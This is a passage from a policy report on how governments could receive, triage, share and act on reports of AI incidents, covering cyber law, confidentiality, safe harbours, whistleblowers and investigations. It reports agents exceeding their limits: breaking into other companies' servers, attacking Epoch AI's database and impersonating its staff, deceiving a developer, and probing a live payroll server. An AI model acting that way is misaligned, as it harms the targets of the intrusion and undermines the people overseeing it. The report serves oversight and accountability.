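Cyber incident reporting is the most tempting existing channel because it has round-the-clock staff, secure systems and experience with companies that are reluctant to report. The main American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), requires operators in 16 sectors, such as energy, transport and finance, to report substantial cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

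These duties take effect only under a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. In 2025, Gailmard and colleagues still described the final rule as forthcoming, and CISA then pushed its target date back to May 2026. In November the White House task force called for clearer and less duplicative reporting requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). An AI regime that relied on CIRCIA would face the same delay and the same argument over its scope.

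As introduced in November 2025, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill follows a similar plan. It would require operators of essential services, large data centres and companies that run other firms' IT to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Both would go to the sector's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. The bill would also widen the definition of an incident to include events capable of doing significant harm, which would cover some near misses that the present rules leave out. It would not cover a company merely because that company develops a foundation model.

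| Event | Does it fit a cyber channel? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy Alder's weights | Yes, if the law covers the developer |
| An Alder agent breaks into another company's servers | Yes, but the duty falls on the victim |
| Criminals use Alder to attack a water company | Yes, though the report may not mention AI |
| An agent files a practice form on a live government site | No, because nobody's security failed |
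| A user gets help with a pathogen | No |
| Alder passes a capability threshold | No, because nothing has gone wrong |

Such a channel has limits. For example, a cyber regulator would see no incident in the visa applications, because the State Department's systems worked as designed.

Cyber laws also tend to put the duty to report on the organisation that was attacked. This makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, who will not file a report. When the attacker is an AI agent, its developer often knows far more than the victim, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face breach. A law that sends AI incident reports through a cyber channel should therefore require the developer to report as well.

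The legal protections have the same bias. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share signs of cyber threats with the government or each other. EconoTimes reports that it expires on 11 December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, a developer would have trouble claiming its protection for a report about a stray visa form, because that is hard to describe as a cyber threat.

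A cyber agency could still receive the reports, as long as the form has a separate category for AI incidents without a breach and someone trained in AI reads the reports in that category. Otherwise, staff may close them because there was no breach.

### What 830 reports in 16 days would do to an office

A surge in breach reports has tested the capacity of Japan's privacy regulator. It received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from under seven to about 52, roughly eight times as many. Many of the attacks are thought to involve AI.

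Suppose a full review takes an official four hours, and treat every day as an eight-hour working day:

spring: 7 reports × 4 hours = 28 hours a day, or about 3.5 officials

October: 52 reports × 4 hours = 208 hours a day, or 26 officials

If 52 reports arrived each day, an office that can read ten a day would have 672 unread reports after 16 days. If the rate then dropped back to seven a day, the office would clear three old reports a day and need more than seven months to catch up.

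Triage could reduce the number of officials needed from 26 to four. If an official spends ten minutes on each report and selects one in ten for full review, the first reading takes about nine hours a day and the full reviews about 21. Officials may set aside reports that need full review, so the office should also review a small random sample of those set aside.

The first person to read a report needs questions they can answer in ten minutes, such as whether the harm is still going on, whether other organisations could have the same problem, and whether the report mentions stolen model weights, a weapon or an agent outside its developer's control. Legal tests are much less useful at this stage. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, give the example of deciding whether an event infringes EU obligations on fundamental rights, which is impractical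 under time pressure. They suggest agreeing on measurable proxies beforehand and testing them on real cases.

The strongest reason to keep AI reports out of the ordinary cyber queue is the risk of a surge like Japan's. If capable hacking models spread, breach reports will multiply just when developers have the most to report about their models' behavior. A notification about Alder could be number 640 in the queue. There are few frontier developers, so their reports should go into a separate queue with named readers. The office also needs an agreement to borrow staff from other agencies, since it cannot recruit and vet specialists within 16 days.

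### The British case

The United Kingdom has capable regulators but no general recipient for reports about foundation models. The medicines regulator takes reports of faulty medical devices, the Information Commissioner takes reports of data breaches, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks. Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued in 2024 that this gap left the department responsible for AI without a central, up-to-date picture of what was going wrong. Shaffer Shane was particularly concerned about incidents that no regulator would collect, including those involving highly capable foundation models and the government's own use of AI in public services.

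If Alder were on sale in Britain, a report of a wrong dose from a medical app would probably reach the medicines regulator, and a report of a leak of patients' records would reach the Information Commissioner. Neither regulator would necessarily learn that both incidents involved the same model. No British law would require anyone to report that Alder had helped a user with a toxin, or that it had passed a capability threshold. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to understand such a report, since it tests leading models, but it depends on the companies' cooperation.

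Britain does not seem close to passing a dedicated law. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering, among other things, the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain would be in an awkward position if it asked other countries to disclose incidents but had no means of receiving incident reports itself.

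The UK government could do quite a lot without a new law. Every regulator could add two questions to its existing forms, asking whether AI was involved and which model. The regulators could send copies of those reports to the AI Security Institute, as far as the law on confidential information allows. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre could set up a shared address for developers' reports, with the centre handling intrusions and the institute handling everything else. Neither body fines companies, which might encourage developers to be candid. These steps would bring the scattered reports together, but developers would still decide whether to disclose a dangerous capability unless Parliament required them to.

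### Duplicate reports and equivalent rules

One event can produce many reports. A 2023 US Department of Homeland Security study counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies, and AI laws add more. For example, if an Alder agent deceived its developer in a way that counts as a critical safety incident under the state laws, and knocked out a listed bank's payment system in 2027, the event could require reports under both the AI laws and the federal cyber rules.

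| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its federal banking regulator | 36 hours |
| Bank | CISA, once CIRCIA's rules apply | 72 hours |
| Bank | The Securities and Exchange Commission | 4 business days after finding the incident material |
| Alder's developer | New York's office | 72 hours |
| Alder's developer | California's emergency office | 15 days |

The bank's three reports overlap heavily. To avoid such duplication, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point through which companies would report once under several laws on cybersecurity, data protection and finance.

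The bank knows what failed and which customers lost access, while the developer knows what the agent was trying to do, so a government should keep both reports and make them easy to match. The first office to hear of the event could issue a reference number for everyone else to quote, so that officials don't count five reports of it as five incidents.

SB 53's equivalence clause deals with overlap by letting a developer follow a federal reporting standard that the emergency office has designated. The standard must be intended to address catastrophic risk, and the office must revoke the designation if the standard stops qualifying.

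The clause saves developers work, but the federal standard does not have to require them to report to California. If the state designated a standard that required reports only to the federal government, its own office might stop receiving reports from the companies that chose to follow that standard. California should therefore designate a federal standard only after the federal agency has agreed to send the state copies of the reports.

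California probably could not call the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA equivalent to a 15-day reporting duty that also covers models in public use, because the guidance sets no binding deadline and concentrates on training and evaluation. A standard from Michael's group might qualify later if it included deadlines.

The EU has a narrower version. If a provider of certain high-risk systems already reports under equivalent EU rules, as some financial companies do, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids reporting the same incident to two authorities, but AI specialists depend on the financial regulator to tell them about a faulty model.

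### When a report should go abroad

A foundation model is usually on sale in many countries at once, so an incident in one may be a warning to the others. Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria, applied in order, for deciding when a country should escalate an incident internationally:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is not in an excluded field, such as military use.
3. If it involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control, the country escalates at once.
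4. Otherwise, officials decide whether to assess it alone or with related events.
5. They rate the harm on a five-level scale and escalate if it is severe enough.
6. If it is not, they ask whether containing it requires help from other countries.
7. They ask whether any irreversible harm reaches beyond the country.
8. If nothing has happened yet, a near miss still justifies an alert when it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share.

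The third step is the most valuable. When someone steals Alder's weights, the developer sees the theft but probably none of the later damage, which may happen on another continent. Waiting for confirmed harm would use up the time other governments have to prepare. A report of the police tip in Philadelphia, by contrast, might go abroad only as a near miss, if other developers' agents could make the same mistake.

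Public health has used a simpler test since 2007. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, each country has a contact point that others can reach at any time. Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the country notifies the organisation within 24 hours. An AI version could keep the first three questions and add the immediate triggers from Gomez and Machado's third step. Eight criteria are probably too many for a duty officer to apply at night, but they would suit the specialists who review the case the next morning.

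No international body has the health organisation's role for AI, and many countries would have nobody to receive a notification. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for notifying others of risks across borders, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. About 40% had reasonably stable arrangements for emergency response and recovery. Notifying a country that has neither may do no good, so exercises matter as much as the rule on when to notify.

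States worry about what such messages reveal. A hostile government could learn the method from an alert that explains exactly how Alder helped with a toxin. The first message can be limited to the model's name, the type of danger, the systems at risk and what the recipient should do. Allies with secure channels can exchange the technical details later.

Governments could start without a treaty by exchanging the names and phone numbers of their contact points and testing them every few months. With a working list, an American official who heard that one of OpenAI's agents had breached Australia's Medicare portal could have called the right person in Canberra the same day.

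## Securing candid reports and acting on them

A developer that has decided to report an incident still has to decide how much to admit. Suppose its monitoring software flagged an agent a week before the agent tried to enter a live server, and nobody read the alert. Every other company that runs agents would benefit from knowing this, but a regulator considering a fine, a customer with a damaged database, and perhaps a prosecutor could use it against the company. The company's lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording, such as that it has "identified improvements to its alert process".

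When agents break into systems, prosecution is the more remote danger in the United States. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and that nobody is clearly responsible when an agent acts by itself. A candid report could supply some of the missing proof, for example by showing that managers knew agents were leaving the test environment and let them continue.

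Governments can encourage a developer to report candidly by reducing the harm it faces from disclosure or by penalising silence. Most of these measures make it harder for others to hold the developer to account.

### Confidentiality and removing names

California relies mainly on confidentiality. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries on internal use and employees' reports of danger from the state's public records law. Officials must also weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they pass a report to the Legislature, the governor or another agency.

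The exemption covers only the state's copy. A plaintiff can still ask a court to make the developer hand over its own copy, so the exemption protects the company more from publicity than from lawsuits. It also prevents the public from checking whether officials acted on a report. An auditor with access to the files could do some of that checking, and the state could publish old reports once developers have fixed the flaws.

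Sharing reports without the developer's name lets other companies learn from them. A competitor may still guess whose report it is, so it is often safer to share only the lesson, such as "search test environments for live passwords". But customers then can't avoid a developer that keeps making the same mistake, and victims can't find out who harmed them. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the voluntary federal practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Whatever the state publishes, the developer should have to give its name to anyone its agent has harmed.

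### Safe harbours and penalties for silence

Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI wants governments to pilot such arrangements first.

CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, already contains a carefully drafted safe harbour. Plaintiffs may not use a company's report, or any document written solely to prepare it, as evidence. In most cases, regulators may not base enforcement on information they got only from the report. Both can still use server logs and emails that existed anyway, so a company can't keep those records out of court by attaching them to a report.

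A rough calculation shows why a small fine achieves little without such protection. Suppose an agent corrupts a customer's records, and the developer expects a frank report to cost it $5 million in claims and delays. If it stays silent, it expects a 20% chance of being found out, in which case it would pay the same $5 million plus California's maximum fine of $1 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $1.2 million, compared with $5 million for reporting.

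cost of reporting = $5 million

expected cost of silence = 0.2 × ($5 million + $1 million) = $1.2 million

The state would have to raise the fine to $20 million to make the two costs equal. But if a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $1 million, and silent companies did not qualify for it, reporting would be slightly cheaper even with the present fine. (Many companies would report anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation.)

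The developer's $4 million saving most likely comes at the expense of the customer, who will find it harder to prove a claim. A pilot should therefore start with near misses, which leave nobody to compensate. It might run for two years and protect any report that arrives within 72 hours. A developer would lose the protection if it falsified the report or failed to make a fix it had promised. A state can offer only limited protection. California, for example, could waive its own fines, but it can't stop a federal agency or a plaintiff in a Texas court from using the underlying facts.

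Kolt and colleagues also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. If audits raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%, the expected cost of not reporting in the example would rise to $3 million. Such penalties do little to weaken accountability, but they give a company a reason to monitor less, so they should be paired with a duty to monitor.

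*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies, which would enforce standards and organise peer review of incidents. Companies that pay towards each other's losses may ask harder questions than an official would. But they would also share an interest in keeping bad news among themselves, so a government would still need reports made directly to it.

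Some organisations are candid without legal protection. In October the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for non-existent answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, both organisations published accounts on the same day, and Trajectory's included a gap in oversight that opened when a manager went on medical leave. Neely thinks each was frank because it knew the other would publish. Two reports are weak evidence, as Neely concedes, and the agents had harmed nobody. Even so, a developer is likely to write a more honest report if it knows that the victim or an outside investigator will write one too.

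### Protected channels for staff

Employees often know about a failure before the managers who would have to report it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

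This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer who happens to see an alarming log, may not be covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

A company can't easily answer an anonymous accusation from an employee, who may be mistaken or have a grudge. A confidential channel like aviation's, in which an official can call the employee back with questions, is usually better than an anonymous one.

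A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the rules are for employees who deal with outside evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the company said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not connect it with METR or Hugging Face. The company did not disclose the specific violations.

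The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reject this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an 8 October letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they maintain that they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR, he says, was his job.
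- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. The letter says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and senior staff knew of the work. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

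They also deny leaking a story about a less monitorable model to the press, and fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to limit METR's access.

Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing what OpenAI's investigation found. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, or it will not give evaluators much access. But the dismissals may make other employees more cautious whichever account is right, because they don't know what the three did wrong. SB 53 would probably not have protected a conversation with METR in any case, since it doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A law could require such rules in writing before an investigation begins, and protect employees who follow them.

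### Independent investigations

GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU requires none, even when a company has notified the AI Office. The investigation by METR's staff and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI's consent. In 2024, CSET proposed a permanent agency to conduct such investigations.

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. The president appoints its five members for fixed terms, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to one party. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take parts and records, issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath. The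 board can't fine anyone or write rules, but it can make recommendations, and the secretary of transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

The board's independence has limits, as President Trump showed by dismissing its vice chair in 2025. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an attempt to apply the same model to hacking, was much weaker because it rested on an executive order and could not compel anyone to give evidence. The government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. An AI board would need a statute and its own power to demand evidence.

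U.S. law also addresses the conflict between learning and liability in the transport board's investigations. The U.S. Code bars any part of a board report from evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. This bar covers the board's conclusions, including the probable cause. Parties may still use the investigators' factual reports in court, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

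The crash of United Airlines Flight 232 at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989 shows why the distinction between facts and the board's conclusions matters. According to *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (N.D. Ill., 1991), the aircraft had lost all hydraulic power, and 112 of the 296 people on board died. The board concluded that United's inspectors had missed a crack in an engine part. A jury that heard this conclusion might have treated it as the verdict, which would have given airlines good reason to dispute every sentence of the board's reports. Victims could still use the investigators' work to prove the condition of the engine part, because that is a fact.

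It is not always easy to tell which material from an investigation can be used in court. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case about a helicopter company in which one side argued that it was relying only on factual information from an investigation. The court still struck out the board's report and parts of an expert's statement based on it. Victims may therefore have to pay an expert to establish a cause that the board has already found. Their lawsuits can also stall while they wait for the board to release data or wreckage.

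That trade-off seems worthwhile for AI, provided that victims can get the logs and the factual report. Finding experts is a harder problem, because most people who understand a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor. The NTSB borrows engineers from manufacturers and airlines but keeps the companies' lawyers and insurers off its investigations. An AI board would have to borrow people in the same way.

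### What developers have to keep

An AI investigator can do something that a crash investigator cannot, which is to run the same agent again under the same conditions. This works only if the developer has kept everything, so GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. A reasonable list would include:

- the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools
- complete records of what the agent did, including any written reasoning
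- network and login records from the systems it could reach
- every alert, with the time and the name of whoever read it

The federal practices recommend collecting and retaining evidence, and Hoefer notes that they call for tamper-resistant logs. Ordinary logs are not enough when an agent may have gained administrator rights over the server that holds them. How to collect evidence is still unsettled, and NIST lists it among its areas for future work.

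Developers have to keep logs for longer than an incident can go unnoticed. Anthropic took at least seven weeks to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the incident left to examine. The EU will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and signatories of its Code of Practice keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years. One year would be a sensible minimum for logs of a developer's own tests and internal use.

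Keeping a year's records of agent tasks would take little storage for a company with its own data centres. The record of a task that produces a million tokens takes up about 4 megabytes as plain text, so a developer that ran a million such tasks a day would need about 1,460 terabytes for the year. Privacy is a much stronger objection than storage when the records contain customers' conversations. Developers could keep those records for a shorter period, with a duty to preserve the relevant ones as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

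### A model report

A good report starts with a short notice, followed by updates that correct it, explain the cause, and record the evidence, the fixes and the lesson for others. In the invented example below, a model called Rowan passes a threshold for hacking ability and is then involved in a near miss.

| Part and date | Contents |
|---|---|
| Threshold notification, 3 March | Rowan broke into 36 of 50 practice networks without help. The threshold is 25. Testers used the developer's best tools and allowed three attempts per network. Forty employees have access, and no customers. |
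| First notice, 19 March | At 21:10 on 18 March, a Rowan agent in a test found a password for the live payroll server and tried twice to log in. A firewall blocked it. Staff stopped the test at 21:40. They do not yet know how the password got there. |
| Update, 26 March | The agent tried three times on 18 March, not twice. It had also tried on 11 March. The monitor raised an alert that day, but nobody read it. |
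| Root cause, 17 April | An engineer had copied a settings file containing the password into the test environment. Alerts went to the mailbox of a team that no longer existed. |
| Evidence kept | Model version, instructions, tools, agent records, network logs and alerts for March, all until April 2031. |
| Corrective action, 15 May | Staff changed the password on 19 March, and alerts have gone to an engineer on duty since 26 March. An outside tester repeated the test 100 times without a login attempt. A search of the other test environments is due by 30 June. |
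| Lesson to share | Search for live passwords before each test, and check that somebody receives the alerts. |

The threshold notification should make officials take the three failed logins in the first notice more seriously than they would if a weak model had made them. Rowan had already broken into most of the practice networks, so it might have got much further without the firewall. The unread alert is the detail that other developers most need to know and that lawyers would most want to remove. The developer disclosed it only because it had to send an update.

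### Checking the fixes

GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, having someone follow up, and sharing the lessons with the whole industry. The federal practices also advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before their agents resume work. In July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests only two days after its staff found the compromised server. A regulator could require the developer to explain in writing why a restart is safe.

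Each fix should have a deadline, a responsible person and a test. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the test needs many repetitions. Suppose the Rowan agent tried to log in to the payroll server in one run out of 20. Even if the developer had fixed nothing, ten repeat runs would all be clean about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A hundred repeat runs would all be clean only about 0.6% of the time. The outside tester in the example had good evidence that the fix worked in that environment, but no evidence about other environments.

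### Telling whether reporting works

A rise in reports can mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest. Matias and Zhang describe how, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Many of the extra incidents in 2026 became known because people started looking for them.

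Discoveries by outsiders help to separate the two explanations. Suppose that victims, researchers and journalists find 12 incidents each year without using the developers' reports:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that developers reported | 20 | 60 |
| Incidents that outsiders found | 12 | 12 |
| Incidents on both lists | 3 | 9 |
| Estimated total | 80 | 80 |

In year 1, developers had reported three of the outsiders' 12 incidents, or 25%. If they reported 25% of all incidents, their 20 reports imply a total of 80. In year 2, they had reported 75% of the outsiders' incidents, so their 60 reports again imply a total of 80. Reports tripled, but the estimated number of incidents did not change. The estimate is rough because a sample of 12 is small, and it is probably too low because conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists.

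Time to detection is another useful measure, but it can rise temporarily when a developer starts looking harder for incidents. A developer that searches its old logs for the first time will find incidents from a year ago, which will raise its average time to detection. Officials should therefore look separately at incidents that began after the search.

Repeat failures show whether anyone learned from a report. In the Trajectory case, staff redirected the agents to a local copy of Epoch's website, but the agents went back to the live site twice. A regulator could count how often the same cause recurs at the same company, and how often it appears at other companies after the lesson has been circulated. It could also publish the share of promised fixes that developers completed on time and an outsider tested.

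California will soon provide a first set of official figures. Every year from 1 January 2027, its emergency office must report to the Legislature on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires the office to aggregate and anonymise the information. Since the state did not consider even the Hugging Face breach reportable, the first total could be very small or zero. Such a total would reflect the definition of a reportable incident more than the safety of the models.

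The office's report would be more useful if it also gave the number of reports received that did not meet the definition, the typical delay before detection and the number of unfinished fixes. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of employees' reports, starting on the same date. If employees described incidents that their companies had not filed, the state would have an independent check on the companies' reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their precautions while government bodies verify their claims. It says one of California's remaining tasks is to get the government enough information about serious incidents.
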